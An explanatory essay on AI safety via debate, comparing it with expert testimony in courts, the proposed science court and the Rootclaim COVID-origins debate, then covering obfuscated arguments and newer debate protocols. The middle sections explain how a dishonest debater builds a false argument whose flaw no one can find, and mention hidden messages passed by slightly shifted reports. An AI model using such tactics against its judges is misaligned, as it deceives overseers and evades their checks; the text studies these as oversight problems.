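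Kovera reports that jurors who score high on "need for cognition" seem to understand the problem of a missing control group better than those who score low. Need for cognition is a psychological measure of, roughly, how willing someone is to think hard.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017). They recruited people with high and low need for cognition to judge a trial with two opposing experts, one of whom had much better research. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard one about the flaws in the weaker expert's research. The opponent's questions about the flaws made jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality, and so more likely to side with the better research. Jurors with a high need for cognition were also more likely to side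 with it, again because they noticed the difference.

When these jurors deliberated in groups, those who favoured the better research persuaded the others more easily if they talked about the experts' credentials and similar cues. That helped the groups reach the right verdict. Relying on such cues is risky, because the worse expert may have the more impressive degree.

Lawyers can expose a flaw in cross-examination only if they notice it, and they often don't. Kovera and her colleagues described an expert's study to lawyers, varying whether its design had serious flaws. Whichever version they saw, nearly all the lawyers (95% overall) said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Such indiscriminate objections don't help a jury tell good research from bad. Trial judges who read the same materials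 were equally willing to admit both. In AI debate, the opposing expert asks the questions. A 1977 article from the Cato Institute recommended the same for US regulators, with experts cross-examining other experts once officials had identified the critical technical questions.

Jurors who can't follow the testimony look for other signs of who is right. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied how complex the testimony was and how strong the expert's credentials were, because they expected complexity to make jurors rely on something other than content. Salerno and colleagues, summarising research of this kind, say that difficult language makes jurors less likely to recognise flaws in the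 science and more likely to rely on credentials, fees and how often the expert testifies.

*Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) found that varying how much a forensic expert appeared to know had too small an effect on mock jurors' decisions to be of practical use. This is a problem for Goldman's indirect way of learning from an argument.

### Experts who testify together

Some courts in Australia and Canada have changed the order of events. In concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers also call "hot tubbing", the procedure has four steps:

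1. Each side hires its own expert, as usual.
2. Before the trial, the experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree.
3. At the trial, the judge announces the points on which they agree.
4. The experts then testify together about the remaining points. Each explains their opinion, they question each other, and the judge and lawyers question them both.

Concurrent evidence, like structured debate, lets experts challenge each other directly. An engineer who hears a colleague misuse a fatigue formula can object at once, without first having to explain the formula to a lawyer.

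*Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that working together makes experts less partisan, another benefit that courts hope for. People trained in clinical psychology, some leaning towards the prosecution and some towards the defence, assessed whether a defendant was criminally responsible for his part in a bank robbery. Those who testified concurrently wrote much the same reports as those who testified in the traditional way, and their testimony differed very little. Experts in both groups favoured the side they started on, and this bias did not shrink as the case went on.

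There is little evidence on whether concurrent testimony makes laypeople more accurate. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016), Australian courts don't use it in jury trials, so their experience with it is mostly with professional judges. The fact sheet named only two American examples, from 2003 and 2005, and said no empirical studies from the United States were available.

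A council can have the two engineers write a joint report at little cost, and should probably do so before any debate. The report will save time even if neither engineer becomes less partisan.

### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted an institution for technical disputes that governments have to settle before scientists reach a consensus. Jurs (2010) tells the history of this idea in *Science Court*. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual scientific advisory committees because their members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public. In 1967 he proposed to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political parts, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added a permanent body of distinguished people as judges, and cross-examination by the opposing advocate.

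In 1976 a task force in President Ford's administration, chaired by Kantrowitz, turned the idea of a science court into a detailed plan. Each side would submit statements of fact, and the court would accept any that both sides agreed on. Advocates would argue about the rest before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. In a dispute about a cracked bridge girder, for example, a judge might be an aircraft engineer who understands metal fatigue but has no stake in bridges. The court would publish the uncontested statements, its findings on the contested ones, and the questions it had no basis to decide. It would not recommend what the government should do.

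More than 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The task force still intended to run a test case, but political support fell after the November election. The best-known attempt to use the procedure concerned the route of a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, and it never reached a hearing. By 1980 few people took the idea seriously. Nobody had tried it on a major dispute, so no results show whether it would have been accurate.

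Jurs sums up the critics' opinion with a phrase from Banks's (1980) review of the affair, "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable." Their most common objection was that facts and values do not separate cleanly. The critic Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions are significant already involves political judgement. For example, a hearing on the strength of the girder might draw attention away from how a closure would affect people across the river.

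Supporters could answer that many questions do separate into technical and political parts. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* gives the example of President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. A science court could have judged whether the shield was technically feasible and how its cost compared with that of the alternatives, and left others to decide whether to deploy it. This seems partly right, but someone first has to define "feasible", and a shield that stops 90% of missiles may count as a success or a disaster depending on the argument. Politicians would have to set that threshold before the hearing, much as the council has to say which vehicles the bridge should carry.

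Critics also feared that a hearing would make uncertain claims seem settled. An official finding might discourage further research or carry more authority than its authors intended, and some critics compared the court to Orwell's *1984*. The plan's main protection was the list of questions without findings, which would help only if the judges recognised how little they knew. If a science court had ruled on the EmDrive in 2018, it might have attributed the false thrust to magnetism, as several experts did, and the Dresden group's later tests would then have contradicted an official finding.

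Another objection was that anyone competent to judge would probably have firm views already, which is why the task force wanted judges from neighbouring fields. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because their rules are designed to ensure fairness. Casper doubted that the court needed scientist-judges. He thought ordinary decision-makers could weigh the facts well enough, and that such judges would be unnecessary if the public took part earlier. Responding to the failure in Minnesota, Kantrowitz wrote that merely suggesting a science court had been useful in other disputes.

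### The Rootclaim debate

A privately financed debate on the origin of COVID-19 worked much like a science court, and its judges' verdicts became public in early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes it in detail. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that assigns probabilities to the evidence in disputed cases and combines them with Bayes' rule. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at a market.

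The two sides chose two judges together and paid each judge $5,000. Will van Treuren had a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. In each of three video sessions, both sides presented their arguments and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The first session covered the early cases. The second covered the genetics of the virus, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin replacing Wilf, and the third covered how to combine the evidence. Both judges decided for Miller.

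Each judge spent about 100 hours on the case, about 15 of them watching and moderating. The other 85 went to checking the debaters' claims and writing the verdicts, about 30,000 words for Stansifer and 10,000 for van Treuren. Barnes and colleagues wanted their judges to decide in at most ten minutes, about one six-hundredth of that time. Stansifer and van Treuren also knew far more about the subject than a typical juror. If two scientists need 100 hours each, a councillor who hears two engineers for an afternoon can't expect to check everything that matters.

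Wilf mentioned a Mr Chen, who seemed to have fallen ill on 8 December 2019, before the first known case at the market, and to have had no connection to the market. Miller replied that Chen had gone into hospital that day with dental problems and caught the virus there on 16 December. Wilf answered that this account came from an anonymous interview, and that Chen must have caught the virus from somebody in any case. A layperson can follow this exchange, but it settles very little, and the debaters spent their time on dozens of similar points.

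Wilf complained that Miller had won these small disputes while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. Miller remembered the details of many studies and had slides ready for almost any challenge, so Wilf wanted future debates to be in writing. His complaint also matters for debates that use recursion, because a case built from many separate pieces of evidence can survive the loss of one, whereas a single false step ruins a calculation. Debaters therefore need to choose a claim on which the whole conclusion depends, and a dispute like this may not have one.

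Wilf's other complaint was about exaggeration. Miller put the chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000. Wilf had deliberately avoided such extreme figures in case his own reasoning was wrong. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, argued that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they ended up with a kind of average, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose one debater says a fact favours their side by 10,000 to 1, the other says a different fact favours theirs by 20 to 1, and each dismisses the other's fact as worthless (1 to 1). A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two opinions on each fact gets

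$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{20 \times 1} \approx 4.5$$

so the bolder debater comes out ahead by about 22 to 1. The scoring rule of Barnes and Christiano, which penalises overconfidence, works only when someone later learns the truth. The judges in this debate denied that the calculations had decided their verdicts, and Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was even appropriate.

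The calculated odds seem to have been a poor guide. Six people who followed the debate, including both debaters and both judges, calculated the odds, and their results differed by a factor of about $10^{23}$. Miller's figure was the most extreme, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later explained that he had not meant it seriously. Without his figure, the results still differed by a factor of about ten million, and the four neutral participants' results differed by a factor of about 50.

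The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the verdicts can't show how accurate the procedure is. A group of experienced forecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 75% at about the same time, but they had used the debate as one of their sources. The blog's author, who held the stakes for the bet, raised his estimate from 50% to 90%. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis gave an even higher probability that the virus came from a laboratory. A debate can evidently inform an undecided audience without bringing the two experts closer together.

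### What the rules of AI debate would change

The procedures differ in who asks the questions, who decides, and how far they narrow the dispute:

| Procedure | Who questions the experts | Who decides | How far it narrows the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary jury trial | Mostly lawyers | Laypeople | The sides may agree on some facts |
| Concurrent evidence | Each other, the judge and lawyers | Usually a professional judge | To the points in dispute |
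| Science court (never tried) | The opposing advocate | Scientists from neighbouring fields | To contested statements of fact |
| Rootclaim debate | The opponent and the judges | Two scientists | To three broad topics |
| Structured debate (Barnes and colleagues) | The opponent | A layperson | To one claim |

Only structured debate makes a layperson's verdict depend on a single claim. It also limits length and requires each side to concede or challenge every objection. Courts have neither rule but could adopt both. They can't question a copy of a witness, but they could question a second expert for each side instead.

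AI debaters also give the judge fewer distractions. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* lists an expert's appearance, gender and pay among the things that can influence jurors. Two copies of one AI model don't differ in any of these, or in credentials, so a judge can't favor one over the other on those grounds.

Scepticism is harder to remove, and the experiments on AI debate may have hidden it. People in those experiments usually became more accurate, while jurors who heard opposing experts often just became doubtful. This may be partly because the experimenters made people choose between two answers. Someone who distrusts both debaters still has to pick one, and may then think about which argument is better. A juror can dismiss both experts and decide on other grounds, and a council can dismiss both engineers and leave the bridge as it is. Experiments that let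 judges answer "I believe neither" would show how often people dismiss both sides.

No rule makes a judge willing to think hard, gives the judge 85 hours for checking, or stops people from mistaking an expert's understanding for their own. *You Understand, So I Understand* describes a "community of knowledge" effect, in which people feel they understand something better because they know someone else understands it. In a setting with expert testimony, the effect raised people's trust in the expert and their confidence that they could explain the matter themselves. A councillor who has just heard a clear account of metal fatigue should therefore try to explain the disputed step aloud, with both engineers listening, before voting.

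## Arguments whose flaw no one can find

A debate narrows to the right claim only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often prevent this. They could build a long argument for a false answer in which every step looked sound, and an opponent who knew just as much physics and was sure the conclusion was false couldn't say which step failed. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one of these "obfuscated arguments" for every physics question they were studying, and they had no fix. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that this was possible in theory, but Barnes and Christiano found it happening when people debated in ordinary language.

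### Two water pipes and a ball on a string

Barnes met the problem in late 2019, while playing both sides of a practice debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest side could still argue like this:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, water at a given height has lower pressure where it flows faster.
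2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. So one pipe squirts farther.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw.

The flaw is probably in the third step. Suppose two pipes open one metre below the surface of a tank, one wide with a narrow nozzle at the end and the other narrow along its whole length. Water moves slowly through the wide pipe at high pressure, then speeds up at the nozzle. In the narrow pipe, the water has low pressure but is already moving at full speed. Without friction, both jets leave at $\sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 1}$, or about 4.4 metres per second. A hydraulics engineer would probably notice the flaw within minutes, so whether an argument is obfuscated depends on who is debating it and how long they have.

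The judge could have believed the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter and more compelling. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other instead of checking one small claim. Blackbird, a wind-powered vehicle that travels faster than the wind, supports their caution, because the argument that it required perpetual motion sounded just as compelling and was wrong.

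Another of their problems was about a ball on a string attached to a pole. In one version, the string winds round the pole as the ball circles, and the question is whether the ball speeds up. If we ignore gravity and friction, the ball keeps the same speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to its motion. A skater who pulls in her arms spins faster, which makes the wrong answer tempting, but the comparison fails because the string pulls towards the edge of the pole and not towards its centre.

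The mistake is easy to see in a paragraph, but much harder to see when a debater has spread it over a tree of sub-claims. Barnes and Christiano published such trees for the ball, an iceberg and a train on a circular track. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except to check every claim, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had doubted each part equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader also asked whether other experts could find the flaw, which the team had not tested systematically. The evidence is a small group's experience with its own examples, and nobody has measured how often an outside expert would do better.

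### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw no one can find. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both claims by picking further sub-claims in the same way.

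Suppose an engineer has to argue that a dangerous girder is safe. She claims that its crack stopped growing before 1990, and that a girder whose crack stopped growing by then is safe. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the inspection records are patchy, neither she nor her opponent knows which. She then splits each claim into two more in the same way, using another fact that nobody is sure about. Eventually she is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

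A version in formal logic shows how hard the flaw can be to find. The statement "P implies Q", written $P \Rightarrow Q$, is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let $F$ be the false answer, and let $A$ be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. If $A$ is true, the implication is false, and if $A$ is false, the implication counts as true, so exactly one of the two claims is false.

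To defend any claim $X$ from then on, the debater chooses a new statement $B$, again with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts

$$B \Rightarrow X \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$$

Together these always imply $X$. Their truth depends on $X$ and $B$:

| $X$ | $B$ | $B \Rightarrow X$ | $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True or false | True | True |
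| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

Suppose a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one, and every true claim splits into two true ones. Each level then doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so ten levels give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ final claims with one false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it, and needs to check 512 for an even chance. Recursion doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess which half to attack in each of the ten rounds, so the debate reaches the false claim about once in 1,024 attempts.

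Barnes and colleagues described a similar trick for counting problems. In the prime-counting example, Bob knew which half of the range contained Alice's false count. Suppose instead that both know the true total from a published table, but can count exactly only over short intervals and must estimate over longer ones. Alice gives a total that is 8 too high and spreads the error evenly, so that each half is 4 too high, each quarter 2 and each eighth 1. From then on, only one half of each split is wrong, and the estimates are too rough to show which. If it takes ten more splits to reach an interval they can count, Bob again has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at a false number.

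### Why an honest argument looks the same

Honest arguments are often long and depend on all their steps, so a judge who rejected every argument of that kind would often reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew trees for two honest arguments about their physics problems. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. In the largest disagreement over a final claim, an honest debater would put its probability at nearly 100% and a dishonest one at 96%.

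This small difference matters because the doubts multiply. If an argument has 30 necessary steps, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 74\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.96^{30} \approx 29\%$$

depending on whether each step is 99% or 96% certain. A judge who can't tell 99% from 96% therefore can't tell an argument that is probably sound from one that probably isn't. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.8% sure of every step. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect even 99% from a judge.

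In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who calls a flaw unlikely, and another who is sure there is one but can't say where. In the honest case, every step the judge checks is correct. In the dishonest case, almost every step is. Suppose the judge thinks at first that the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a search would find an existing flaw with probability $f$. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

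$$\frac{1}{2-f}$$

Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a flawed one has a single false claim among its 1,024. If a judge checks 50 claims at random and finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises only to 51%. If an opponent who would find an existing flaw 90% of the time reports none, the probability rises to 91%. The judge therefore needs to know how good the opponent is at finding flaws in this kind of argument.

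Sometimes the judge can tell whether a failure to find a flaw is evidence that there isn't one. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and quick tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find out which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that mathematicians can check the proof behind the quick test, whereas finding factors is notoriously hard. Failing to find an error in the proof is therefore evidence that it is correct, but failing to find a factor isn't evidence that none exists. In the physics problems, the honest debater had no such explanation that the judge could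 follow, and sometimes had only an intuition.

The problem also undermines the earlier complexity results, which assume perfect debaters who always know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. In the analogy, this reduces debate from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which removes most of the power that debate was supposed to add. MA is roughly NP for a judge who may also toss coins. Someone writes out a complete proof of manageable length, and the judge checks it with the help of random sampling.

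### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to accept this limit and work within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other reads all of it and points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount to do. The honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The paper's example is a legal contract drafted by an AI model, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. With this method, a lawyer would have to read only a few disputed sentences.

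An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the opponent no longer has to guess. At five minutes per claim, an engineer could read all 1,024 claims in about 85 hours, roughly as long as each judge in the Rootclaim debate spent checking and writing. But twenty levels of splitting would produce more than a million claims, which would take about ten years to read without a break. The method also assumes that the opponent will recognise a false step when they see it, and that someone can break the whole argument into checkable steps.

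A fixed number of judgements can still be large. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for judgements that vary. The judge settles a disputed step by asking for many independent judgements and averaging them. The number needed depends on $K$, which measures how strongly errors in individual judgements affect the final answer. Under Holland and colleagues' formula for this version, the judge needs more than 19 million judgements of a single step even if $K$ is only 1.

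When a reader suggested in 2020 that debaters write out their arguments beforehand, the team replied that this was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. A council can do the same by requiring both engineers to file their complete calculations weeks before the hearing, so that each has time to check every line of the other's.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes a different approach, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the "prover" and Bob is the "estimator". In outline:

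1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

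When Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one, Alice earns points if she predicted the direction of the error and loses points if she got it wrong. The possible rewards grow each round, so Bob still loses more from a lie exposed late than he gained earlier.

Suppose Alice's case for a false conclusion depends on 30 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one claim is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent with each other, and they give each claim a 29/30 chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and it turns out to be true, Bob was off by only about three percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. To do better, she would have to know which claim is false.

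But Bob can say the same when all 30 claims are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but again off by only three points on each claim, so an honest Alice also earns little. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if Alice's argument is stable, which this one is not. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then has at most a chance $\rho\,\epsilon$ of being wrong, even if the errors fall in the worst possible combination. The lower $\rho$ is, the less errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion.

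A chain of 30 necessary steps has $\rho = 30$. For a sturdier example, suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies show that a drug works, and 60 of them do. To destroy the majority, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong. Each of the 60 then has an average chance of 15/60, or 1/4, of being wrong, so $\rho = 4$. In general, if a share $s$ of the evidence supports the conclusion and a majority decides,

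$$\rho = \frac{s}{s - \tfrac12}$$

With 90% support $\rho$ is 2.25, and with 51% support it is 51.

Stability is needed only for honest arguments to win. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can keep her from profiting on average whether or not the argument is stable, so the method errs towards rejecting sound arguments. The proof also requires Alice to know the answers to all her sub-claims. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims she makes per round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee covers an average over many questions, so it is useful for training an AI model but less useful to a council with a question about one bridge.

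The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct that strategy needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The first version of the paper mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, which broke the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and repaired the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

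In a discussion beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics of the original version. But she didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had published in 2020, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. She saw two remaining hopes, that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice or that someone finds rules that show the judge whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. Another reader asked what happens if one debater, Alice, knows where the flaw is and the other, Bob, doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as copies of one model, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Two human engineers never meet that assumption exactly, because their knowledge always differs somewhat.

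### A simpler rule, and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that covers the same class of problems without Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If her conclusion depends too delicately on them, Bob shows this and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one until the judge checks the last sub-claim.

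In the example of the 90 studies, Bob picks one of the 60 that Alice says support her. If she is lying about having a majority, at least 15 of those 60 claims are false, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. He only needs to understand how the argument fits together. For an argument with $d$ levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least $1/\rho^{d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 191 debates are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. At ten minutes each, they would take the judge about 32 hours. That is a lot for a council, but checking everything would mean going through 729,000 final claims.

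This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they haven't tried it.

They also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if people's judgements are a "black box", meaning that the debaters and the judge can ask for a judgement but can't see how people reach it. For example, in a chain that splits in two at each of ten levels, like the logic example, $\rho$ is 2 and $\rho^{d}$ is 1,024. To be right 95% of the time whether or not there is a flaw, an honest opponent and the judge together must check at least 922 of the 1,024 final claims. Some classical results in complexity theory do better by looking inside the black box. For debate, that would mean something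 like reading the code behind human judgement. Li and colleagues think this is implausible, but they leave open that relaxing the assumption in some other way could lead to better rules. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses one adviser and no opponent, but needs a similar condition. Either errors in a small share of the judgements must not change the result, or the judgements must follow a special algebraic pattern.

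All these guarantees concern only the verdict. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues described how a debater in doubly-efficient debate can send hidden messages by shifting many reports slightly, even when the verdict is correct. A judge who has dealt with obfuscation therefore still can't assume that an honest winner has no other purpose. Doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the information it carries, but a large shift gives the opponent grounds to object. Their remedy gives the judge more work, and they offer it only against this strategy.

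### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train AI models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. The prover argued that an answer was correct and split this claim into sub-claims. The estimator, which could read the story, gave each sub-claim a probability. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided which sub-claims were true. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

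Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover mostly earned negative rewards and hardly changed its behaviour. The larger models did no better, even though the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%. These failures made each other worse, because incoherent sub-claims are hard to label as true or false. The estimator therefore learned from noisy labels, and its erratic probabilities gave the prover nothing consistent to exploit.

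Guan and Hou concluded that the incentives in the theory have a structural mismatch with what models learn in training, and that scale alone doesn't explain it. The experiment seems too weak to show this. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its limitations, and they never tested whether the estimator could resist an obfuscated argument. A model that can't split a simple claim about a story into relevant parts isn't yet playing the game the theory describes. Still, the result is a warning that a proof of good incentives doesn't provide a way to train debaters. Kenton and colleagues did get a benefit from training, but with much stronger models and a simpler exchange between a solver and a critic.

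Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then having it play against the prover. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws would come last.

### Chains and bundles in engineering

Barnes has suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. An engineer often has this choice, because the same conclusion may be available as a chain that one error breaks or as a bundle that survives several:

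| Argument | What would overturn it | $\rho$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stress calculation with 30 necessary steps | Any one wrong step | 30 |
| 50 of 99 similar girders lasted another decade, and a majority decides | Any one wrong record among the 50 | 50 |
| 60 of 90 similar girders lasted another decade, and a majority decides | 15 wrong records among the 60 | 4 |
| Five signs of metal fatigue, any three of which would be enough | Three wrong signs | 1.7 |

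Stress calculations, proofs and computer simulations are chains, and so is an argument that a bridge is safe because all its welds are sound. Diagnoses of failures are more often bundles. The council might hear that the crack began at a weld, that its surface has the fine ridges typical of fatigue, that the steel around it isn't bent, that an old inspection photograph shows a shorter crack, and that traffic has doubled since the bridge opened. If the photograph turns out to show a different girder, the diagnosis is still reasonable.

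A safety margin protects a chain of calculations only against small errors. Suppose the calculated stress is 90 newtons per square millimetre and the limit is 180. If each of five multiplications gives a result 10% too low, the true stress is $90 / 0.9^5$, or about 152, and the girder is still within the limit. But if just one step omits a factor of two, the true stress is 180, which leaves no margin.

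An engineer can also support a chain of reasoning by reaching the same result in other ways. One team could calculate the stress by hand, another could use a computer model, and a third could park a lorry of known weight on the bridge and measure how far the girder bends. If each method has a 10% chance of giving the wrong verdict, and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof along these lines that an honest debater can always find a stable argument if there is enough independent evidence.

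Independence is the hard part, and they acknowledge that a judge may be unable to tell whether evidence is really independent. The hand calculation and the computer model may both take the thickness of the steel from the same wrong drawing. An informal post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what this can cost. If the errors of $n$ pieces of evidence have a correlation of $c$ with one another, they are worth only as much as

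$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

independent pieces. With a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces, and with a correlation of 0.5, no amount is worth more than two. Checking the pieces one at a time won't reveal the problem, since each can be as reliable as it appears. A council can instead ask both engineers which drawings, instruments and assumptions their lines of evidence share, and have someone measure the steel.

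For chains that nobody can turn into bundles, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the possibility of leaving mathematical sub-claims to a computer. Debaters would write proofs of these sub-claims in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and debate only the remaining claims. The software would reject a flawed proof however well a debater had hidden the error. Engineers could do something similar by running the same calculation through independently written programs. This would catch arithmetic errors, but not a formula that is wrong for this kind of girder, so debaters would still need to argue about which formula to use.

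## What a judge without domain knowledge cannot assess

An experienced engineer may know which formula suits an old welded girder without being able to say why. A council can't check the engineer's argument, even though it is short and nobody has hidden a flaw in it.

### Knowledge that has no steps

Barnes thought debate probably wouldn't work very well for knowledge that people get by finding patterns in data. Suppose an engineer who has inspected 2,000 cracked welds looks at a photograph and says that the crack is growing. She can point to its shape, but if her opponent asks why that shape means growth, she can only answer that most cracks that looked like this one grew. Experts can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can argue for it in steps a layperson could verify. Their doubts can be just as hard to explain. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems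 may feel that a particular way of setting one up will get messy, but a judge can't check that feeling.

Combining evidence often takes domain knowledge too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI systems to do AI safety research, warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes discussed a possible complement to debate, imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the problem that people can only train a model on questions that people can answer, while the model may have learned much more from its data. The method looks for written background assumptions that would let people answer well themselves. Let $z$ be a set of assumptions, and let $x_i$ be past cases with known outcomes $y_i$. The method picks the $z$ with the highest value of

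$$\log_2 P(z) + \sum_i \log_2 P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

where people supply both probabilities. The first term measures how plausible they find the assumptions, and the second how well they predict the known cases when they use them.

Suppose the council has records of 200 old cracks, half of which grew. A councillor who knows nothing about cracks gives each outcome a 50% chance, which scores −200 bits. With an engineer's notes on where cracks tend to grow, the councillor can make predictions with 80% confidence that come true 80% of the time, which scores about −144 bits, an improvement of 56 bits. Even if the council had initially given the notes a one-in-a-million chance of being right, that would subtract only 20 bits, so it should adopt them and use them on the new crack. However, an AI model's knowledge might fill far more notes than anyone could read, and the post describes the method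 as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

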